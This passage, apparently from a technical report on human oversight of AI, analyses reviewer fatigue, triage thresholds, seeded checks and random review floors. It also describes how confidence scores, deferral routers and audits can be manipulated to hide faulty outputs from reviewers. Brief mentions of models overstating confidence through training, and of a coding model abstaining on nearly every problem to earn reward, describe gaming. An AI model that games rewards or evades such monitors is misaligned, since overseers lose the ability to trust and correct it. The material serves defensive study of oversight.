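Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, a language model scored the rest, and the system escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold. At these costs, an action that is either safe or should be blocked is worth escalating if the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. Escalating almost everything therefore had the lowest cost. But the cost table assumes that the reviewer always stops a bad action.

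It also assumes that everyone agrees on which actions are bad. Turan had a language model label the set three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance gave 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the three reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

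For the tiring reviewer, Turan used this formula for the chance of stopping a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, but the share of dangerous actions they catch falls to 80% by the 60th review and stays at 20% from the 90th on. Turan then tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that the system allowed or the reviewer missed.

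| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through | If everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, escalating 90 of the 125 actions was much safer than escalating them all.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and used three language models as reviewers, so the result doesn't show how people tire. The set of actions is also small, and one person labelled it. Turan acknowledges these limits and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated experts. Two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, whereas OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1% of real requests. Turan's system can only allow an action or ask about it, while Claude Code and Codex can also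 refuse and look for a safer route, which makes them less dependent on a tired reviewer.

### When fewer reviews catch more

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer's chance of catching each dangerous action in the queue is 90%, minus 0.04 percentage points for every review that day. A useful triage score ranks eight of the ten dangerous actions among the 100 riskiest, while a useless one spreads them evenly through the ranking.

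| Actions reviewed | Chance of catching each dangerous one | Caught, useful score | Caught, useless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 70% | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the useful score, reviewing 100 actions is best. The next action has only a 2 in 900 chance of being dangerous, so reviewing it adds about 0.0019 expected catches. It also makes the reviewer slightly worse at spotting the eight dangerous actions already in the queue, which reduces expected catches by 8 × 0.0004, or 0.0032.

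With the useless score, reviewing everything is best despite the fatigue. The same is true under Turan's formula, because even the most tired reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions. Fatigue therefore justifies escalating fewer actions only if the triage score can identify which ones to leave out.

### How quickly real reviewers tire

The closest measurement for coding agents comes from Anthropic's study, in which testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

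That is a steep fall, but it starts at 17%, whereas Turan's formula starts at 100%. Most of the problem existed before reviewers had time to tire, so cutting the number of requests would solve only part of it. The requests themselves may also be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

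Evidence from security alerts is milder. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers at a university each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer and caught 69% of real attacks on average, compared with 78% for the first. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven real attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a true decline.

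The median share of escalated alarms that were real also fell, from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, but the second group's higher proportion of false alarms explains most of the drop. A person who escalated 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms in both groups would see that share fall from 80% to 39%.

Studies of other kinds of review give mixed results on whether reviewers become less accurate over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport baggage screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined faster. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) found that crowd workers looking for fake profiles became less accurate as they went on, while experts sped up without losing accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), crowd workers' quality stayed steady, though they could stop whenever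 they liked.

Content moderators in India assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland (2025). They often favour the items that take least time, which can leave harmful posts online. Productivity targets probably cause this more than tiredness does, but here too a higher volume makes each review less reliable. None of these studies gives a curve relating volume to reliability that a company could apply to its own reviewers.

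### What tired reviewers do to a sequential test

Sequential tests usually treat a reviewer's label as correct, so missed faults can make a bad batch pass. Reviewer fatigue affects longer tests more, because more of their labels come late in the day.

If an e-process tests the claim that at most 1% of replies are faulty, faults that reviewers miss only slow its growth. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the test may never raise a true alarm. A test that works like an election audit is less safe because it counts every missed fault as evidence that the batch is good.

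Reviewers can also disagree about which actions are unsafe. Turan's cautious reviewer judged 64% of the actions to be unsafe, while the pragmatic reviewer judged 30% to be. With enough labels, a confidence sequence would converge on either figure, depending on who labelled the actions.

### Checking the reviewers

The most direct check is to add test cases with known answers to the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports routinely do this by projecting images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

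About 100 seeded images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which takes about 170 images by their formula. Seeds made up roughly 3% of bags. At that rate, someone who answered 50 approval requests a day would need about 70 days to see 100 seeds. A company could measure a whole team much sooner.

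Seeds can also correct an estimate of how often real outputs are faulty. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded faults and report faults in 3% of real outputs, the corrected rate is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%. Uncertainty about the 60% alone gives a range of about 4.3% to 6%. The correction assumes that the seeds are as hard to spot as real faults. Spreading the seeds through the day would also show whether reviewers get worse as the day goes on. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) similarly injects synthetic attacks to measure how well security teams respond.

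When realistic seeds are hard to make, two people can independently review the same sample. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. They found 16 between them, so about four remain. This works only if they don't tend to miss the same faults, and two people with the same training could easily do so. For Anthropic's testers and classifier, the formula estimates 978 dangerous commands, including 35 that both missed. There were actually 1,053, including 110 that both missed.

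Limiting the number of requests is simpler. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU allows screeners to view X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. For coding agents, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's requests when actions inside a sandbox need no approval. People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual steps. Attackers can exploit a high volume of requests, so limiting it also improves security.

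When people get fewer requests, the classifier makes most of the decisions, so people need to check a random sample of the actions it approves. They can do this afterwards, without holding up work. But if one approved action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who reads 20 a day will see a dangerous one about every 50 days, and may not recognise it.

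## Manipulated confidence scores

A triage score determines which AI outputs people review, so anyone who can change the score can choose which outputs go unreviewed. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty in either direction, to hide errors or to deny service, while the model stays accurate.

In the customer-service company, the 200 least confident replies contain 60 of the day's 100 faults. If someone raises the confidence scores of those 60 enough, they all go out unread. Making 200 good replies look more doubtful than the 60 has the same result, because the reviewers have time for only 200. If the company instead sends reviewers every reply below a confidence threshold, the good replies lengthen the queue instead of displacing the faulty ones.

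Three parties might distort the score:

| Who | Hiding errors | Wasting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| An outside party who alters inputs | A false refund claim gets a confident approval | Doubtful-looking requests fill the queue |
| The operator | Faulty replies go out, and the operator saves on reviewers | Unwanted customers wait for a review they don't need |
| The model, through its training | Wrong answers come with high confidence | Right answers come with low confidence |

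Manipulation that wastes reviews is easier to detect, because reviewers who read 200 good replies in a row will soon suspect the score. When manipulation gives faulty replies good scores, nobody reads those replies, so the company's records look better than usual.

### Changing the score but not the answer

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four models that answer questions about images, an attacker who controls the image can reverse the ranking of the confidence scores without changing any answer. On clean images, the probability that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one was between 0.72 and 0.83. Under attack, that probability fell to 0.09 or less if the attacker knew which answers were right, and to between 0.26 and 0.46 if the attacker did not.

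They also set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. In the worst case, about 86 of every 100 wrong answers would go out instead of 10. In eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers, so the company would have done better without a threshold. An attack aimed at the score the threshold uses had this effect in all twelve.

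A second model that checks the answers helps only while the attacker has no access to it. The probability that such a verifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one averaged 0.66 on clean images, 0.57 when the attacker had no access to the verifier, 0.48 when the attacker could query its scores, and 0.29 when the attacker had full access. Training a more robust score on the answering model's internal signals didn't solve the problem either, because the scores that resisted attack were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

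These attackers had full access to the answering model, as they would with a model whose weights anyone can download. The attacks did not carry over from one model to another. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' main results also leave out confidence measured by agreement among repeated answers, a measure that several methods for AI judges use.

The confidence a language model states in words is also easy to change. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altering the prompt can shift it by very large amounts, and that asking for the answer and the confidence in separate steps helps little.

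### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Learning to defer gives an attacker another target, the trained rule that chooses who gets each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems where developers train only a router to assign cases among an existing model and existing experts. They found that small changes to an input can make the router assign it badly. An attacker may want any bad assignment or a specific one. A fraudster would prefer the weakest reviewer, and a specialist paid per case could profit from being assigned more cases.

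To explain their defence, SARD, we start with the ordinary training loss, which sums τ_j × Φ_j over all the agents (the model and the experts). Φ_j is small when the router clearly prefers agent j, and τ_j is the total cost of all the other agents on that case. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and each expert charges a fee of 0.1. If the model and expert B are wrong and expert A is right, the weights τ_j are 1.2 for the model, 2.1 for A and 1.1 for B, so training pushes the router towards A.

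SARD replaces each Φ_j with

Φ_j(scores / ρ) + ν × (the largest change in agent j's leads that a permitted alteration can cause).

An agent's leads are the gaps between its score and the other agents' scores. If the only agents are A and the model, A might lead by 1 point, and the worst permitted alteration might leave it 0.5 points behind. The case would then go to the model, and the second term would be 1.5ν because A's lead fell by 1.5 points. Training shrinks this term by making the scores less sensitive to small changes in the input. A larger ρ requires bigger leads, and a larger ν puts more weight on stability. SARD also adds a standard loss term that penalizes overly complex routers.

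Montreuil and colleagues prove that their approach is consistent, meaning that a router that does well on the training loss also does well on the cost of its assignments under the worst permitted alterations. The gap between that cost and the lowest achievable cost is at most the main model's shortfall plus a constant times the router's excess training loss. For the smooth loss that SARD uses, the theorem measures this excess against the minimum of a different loss that is never larger than the smooth one, so the bound may stay above zero even after perfect training.

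The guarantee covers alterations up to a chosen size and assumes that they affect only the router, not the agents' answers. It concerns the best achievable assignment, which could still be poor.

This is how accurate the whole system was on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with three simulated experts:

| | Standard router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack seeking any bad assignment | 17.2% | 49.8% |
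| Attack favouring expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack favouring expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack favouring the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD is much more accurate than the standard router under attack but 5.8 points less accurate when there is no attack. If the first kind of attack reaches a share a of the inputs, the standard router's accuracy is 72.8 − 55.6a and SARD's is 67.0 − 17.2a, so SARD is more accurate only when a is above about 15%. For attacks that favour the weak expert, the break-even point is about 10%. Few companies face attacks on a tenth of their inputs. But attackers pick the cases where a mistake benefits them, so SARD could be worth using at much lower rates if those mistakes are expensive.

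Robustness reduced SARD's performance without an attack by less in two other tests. In object detection, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and 39.0 under attack, while the standard method scored 44.4 and 9.7. SARD therefore has the higher average score even if only 2% of inputs are attacked. In predicting house prices, SARD did no worse than the standard method without an attack.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, a follow-up by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), covers systems that train the model and the router together. In these systems, an attacker can make the model give a wrong answer, block a helpful deferral, or cause an unnecessary one. It proposes similar losses for this harder case, and these improved robustness on images and tabular data.

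### An operator who invents doubt

A model's operator may have its own reasons to distort the score. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them, so its model instead reports low confidence, which sends them into a slow and demanding review that many will abandon. The researchers found that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group with almost no effect on its accuracy, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation.

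Confidential Guardian is a method for detecting manipulated confidence scores by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, sorts the cases into bands by confidence, and looks for a band where confidence and accuracy differ. For example, if the model reports 60% confidence for the cases in a band but gets 94% of them right, the gap is 34 percentage points.

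| Task | Group's share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Average gap before and after | Gap in the affected band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9 points |
| Age from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 33 points |
| Everyday objects | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58 points |

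The gap is smallest for the loan and income models, presumably because their predictions really are uncertain for some people in the affected band. An auditor could mistake a gap of nine points for ordinary miscalibration, or mistake ordinary miscalibration for manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

The operator may not want to show its model to an auditor. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The operator commits to a model and proves that the gap in every band is below a public limit. For the loan model, the proof takes 0.42 seconds per reference case, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the model that estimates ages, it takes 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost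 four days.

The method works only if the reference cases include enough of the affected group. A random set of 1,000 loan applicants would include about 22 from the targeted group. As the researchers removed more of the group from the reference set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who has no idea which customers the operator might want to avoid could easily miss them.

The same comparison can expose an operator who raises confidence scores to avoid review, since it measures gaps in both directions. But it requires reference cases of the kind on which the model is overconfident, and reviewers haven't been seeing those cases.

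### Training that rewards seeming sure

A model's scores can also become distorted without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a model to state its confidence c and penalise it by the squared error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest when c = p. The model does best by stating the true probability. Now suppose the people who rate its replies prefer confident ones, which adds a bonus of k × c. The best stated confidence becomes p + k/2, up to a maximum of 100%. With k = 0.2, the model overstates its confidence by ten percentage points, so a reply with a 75% chance of being right comes with a confidence of 85%. A company that defers everything below 80% would send it out.

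A uniform shift like this does little harm to a company that reviews the 200 lowest-scoring replies, because the ranking stays the same. The harm is greater if raters reward confidence more for some topics than for others. If they reward it more for refunds, faulty refund replies will rise in the ranking and leave the review queue.

Rewarding abstention causes the opposite distortion. The coding model that earned points for abstaining did so on almost every problem. Labelling a fresh sample of replies after each round of training would reveal either distortion, provided the sample includes replies with high scores.

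### Gaming a known audit schedule

An operator that reports on its own system can distort those reports as well as the scores. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds, modelled on six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The auditor checks some rounds and flags a report if it differs from the truth by more than the margin allowed for sampling error.

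In one scenario, the company overstates its figure by five percentage points except in the rounds it knows the auditor will check. None of the five audit policies ever detected this. One policy chose its four rounds at random but published them in advance, so the randomness didn't help. Another would have audited every later round after finding a large enough gap, but the company never overstated its figure in a round that was audited.

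When the auditor kept the random choice private, it detected the overstatement in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds, even when the company guessed which four rounds to report honestly. The company would have escaped detection only if it had guessed all four correctly, a one in 495 chance.

Secrecy does not help if the company controls how much evidence the auditor gets. When the simulated company cut the sample behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100, the margin for sampling error grew from 3.1 to 9.8 points, so the five-point overstatement passed every ordinary audit. A rule requiring at least 500 cases exposed it at the first check, but would also flag an honest company with few cases.

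In these simulations, the auditor learns the exact truth, and Burnat and Davidson don't claim that real companies behave this way. Still, the results make it fairly clear that an AI system's auditor should set the sample size, and should draw the sample after the operator has closed the log.

### Thresholds that adapt to an opponent

Most of the thresholds for AI judges stay fixed after calibration. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that adjusts the threshold after every question, using only users' reactions to the answers they see. The paper allows for an adversary who can choose each question after studying everything the system has done so far.

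For each question, ExAUL draws one of 1,000 thresholds at random, favouring those with the lowest losses so far. With a 5% error target and 30,000 questions, a right answer has a loss of 0, an abstention about 0.06 and a wrong answer about 0.99. One user reaction provides information about many thresholds. If users reject an answer that had 70% confidence, every threshold up to 70% is assigned the same loss, because each would have released that answer.

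The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and any confidence score, but it takes many questions to become useful. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, after 30,000 questions the number of errors beyond the 5% target is at most about 7.5% of the questions, with 95% probability. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 1.7 million questions, or 167 days at 10,000 a day. The result is consistent with Kotte's proof that a system that learns the truth only about released answers cannot guarantee a strict limit, because ExAUL may exceed its limit for a long time, though by a shrinking amount.

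In tests with GPT-5.4, ExAUL kept errors within a 20% target over 15,000 questions against an opponent that changed tactics as the threshold moved. When the researchers replaced half of the confidence scores with random numbers, the error rate still moved towards the target, but the system abstained more and took longer. ExAUL did less well when 80% of the questions came from the harder of two datasets. Its error rate was still 13.8% after 60,000 questions, above the 10% target.

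"Adversarial feedback" here means that an opponent chooses the questions and their correct answers, not that users lie. ExAUL counts an answer as right if the feedback is positive. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably give positive feedback, so ExAUL would count the wrong answer as right.

### Which guarantees survive

| Method | What manipulation does | What the guarantee needs |
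|---|---|---|
| Threshold from a calibration set | The error limit fails if bad outputs score better than before | Scores that behave as they did in calibration |
| Agent monitor with a false alarm limit | The limit holds if only bad runs' scores change, but the monitor misses more of them | Good runs' scores that stay the same |
| Online abstention | The error rate still approaches its target, with more abstention | Truthful feedback on every released answer |
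| Test on a random sample | The result stays valid but may take more reviews | An unpredictable draw and trustworthy labels |

In the example of AI judges that compare replies, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 200 of 500 verdicts, and 12 of those 200 (6%) were wrong. If manipulation later lifts 40 more wrong verdicts above the threshold, 52 of 240 accepted verdicts (22%) are wrong, but the error rate measured on the calibration set is still 6%.

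Random sampling avoids this because the score doesn't affect which items are drawn. This is why a risk-limiting audit can withstand a hacked voting machine. Dodge's inspection plan still limits defects when a supplier times them, though less tightly. Prediction-powered inference is also protected. If an attacker made the AI judge pass every reply, the judge's adjustment would be zero and the company would need 200 human labels again instead of 167, but its estimate would stay valid. But SCALE tests batches using the judge's known error rates, so a manipulated judge could lead it to pass a bad batch.

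The selection of outputs for review may be predictable, and reviewers' labels may be unreliable. An input that fools the model may also fool the reviewer, and reviewers may check less carefully when they can see a high confidence score.

### What a random floor can catch

If a random floor gives every reply a chance f of review, the probability that reviewers see none of k hidden errors is (1 − f)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this must be 5% or less, so

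k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

At a review rate of 2%, this gives 2.996/0.0202, or 148.3, so it takes 149 hidden errors. The rule of three gives about the same number, 3/0.02 = 150.

| Random reviews a day | Chance of review | Hidden errors needed | Days, at ten hidden errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 598 | 60 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 200 | 2% | 149 | 15 |

The floor therefore exposes frequent manipulation, but even the largest floor in the table misses a single catastrophic error 98% of the time. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, the required numbers roughly double.

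### Splitting 200 reviews

Each random review replaces a review of one of the replies with the highest risk scores. Suppose the 100 riskiest replies contain 45 faults and the next 100 contain 15. If the company makes r reviews random, up to 100, it catches 0.15r fewer of these faults a day but finds manipulation sooner. On average, 10,000/r hidden errors occur before reviewers see one.

Suppose also that a new manipulation begins once every 100 days, and that a hidden error does four times as much harm as an ordinary fault, because someone chose it. The daily loss, counted in ordinary faults, is

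0.15r + 0.01 × 4 × 10,000/r.

| Random reviews | Reviews by score | Faults given up | Loss from manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 1.5 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| 25 | 175 | 3.8 | 16.0 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 150 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

The minimum is at r = √(400/0.15), or about 52, so roughly a quarter of the reviews should be random. The table leaves out the ordinary faults that random reviews catch, at most two a day.

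The split depends on guesses about how often manipulation happens and how much harm it does, and nobody can measure either well in advance. The square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess, so if manipulation is four times as common as assumed, the best floor only roughly doubles, to 100. With a floor above 100, random reviews would start to displace checks of the 100 riskiest replies.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the first hidden error they see and that the company then stops the manipulation at once. If reviewers must find three such errors before anyone notices a pattern, the best floor is about 89. The calculation also treats the rate of manipulation as fixed. A visible floor might deter some manipulation, as a committed audit rate deters false claims, which would be a reason to set the floor higher.

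The floor can vary between replies. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 replies concern product safety. If the company gives them 25 of its 50 random reviews, each has a 10% chance of review, and 29 hidden errors are enough for a 95% chance of catching one. Among the other replies, the number of hidden errors needed for the same chance rises from 598 to about 1,170.

Even a 10% chance of review is too low for a reply that could do great harm on its own. When ranking replies by expected loss, the company could instead treat every reply as at least 0.1% likely to be wrong. The reply about the recalled heater, with a possible cost of £20,000, would then have an expected loss of at least £20 whatever its confidence score, and would still rank above a refund with an expected loss of £8. An attacker would have to disguise what the reply is about, which is usually harder than changing its confidence score.
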